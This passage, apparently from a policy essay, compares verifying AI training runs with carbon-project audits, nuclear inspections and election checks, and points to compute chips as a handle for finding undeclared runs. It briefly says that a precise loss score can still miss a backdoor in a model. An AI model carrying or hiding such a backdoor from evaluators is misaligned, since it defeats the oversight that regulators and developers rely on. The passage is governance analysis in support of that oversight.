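The warning from carbon projects largely applies to AI training as well. A loss score can be very precise and still miss a backdoor, and a regulator can verify a company's arithmetic perfectly and still get the wrong total if the company decides which runs to include. In both cases, the verifier would do better to question what it is measuring than to enlarge the sample.

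Nuclear inspectors and election officials also benefit from working with physical objects. A kilogram of plutonium or a paper ballot can't be in two places at once. A contributor can copy a dataset or a model in minutes without changing the original, so a matching fingerprint doesn't rule out that someone used the same files for something else. Training also leaves nothing like the radioactive dust that inspectors find on surfaces years later. But it does require chips, which someone has to make, buy, house and power, so a regulator looking for undeclared runs can apply more of the IAEA's methods to chips than to models or data.
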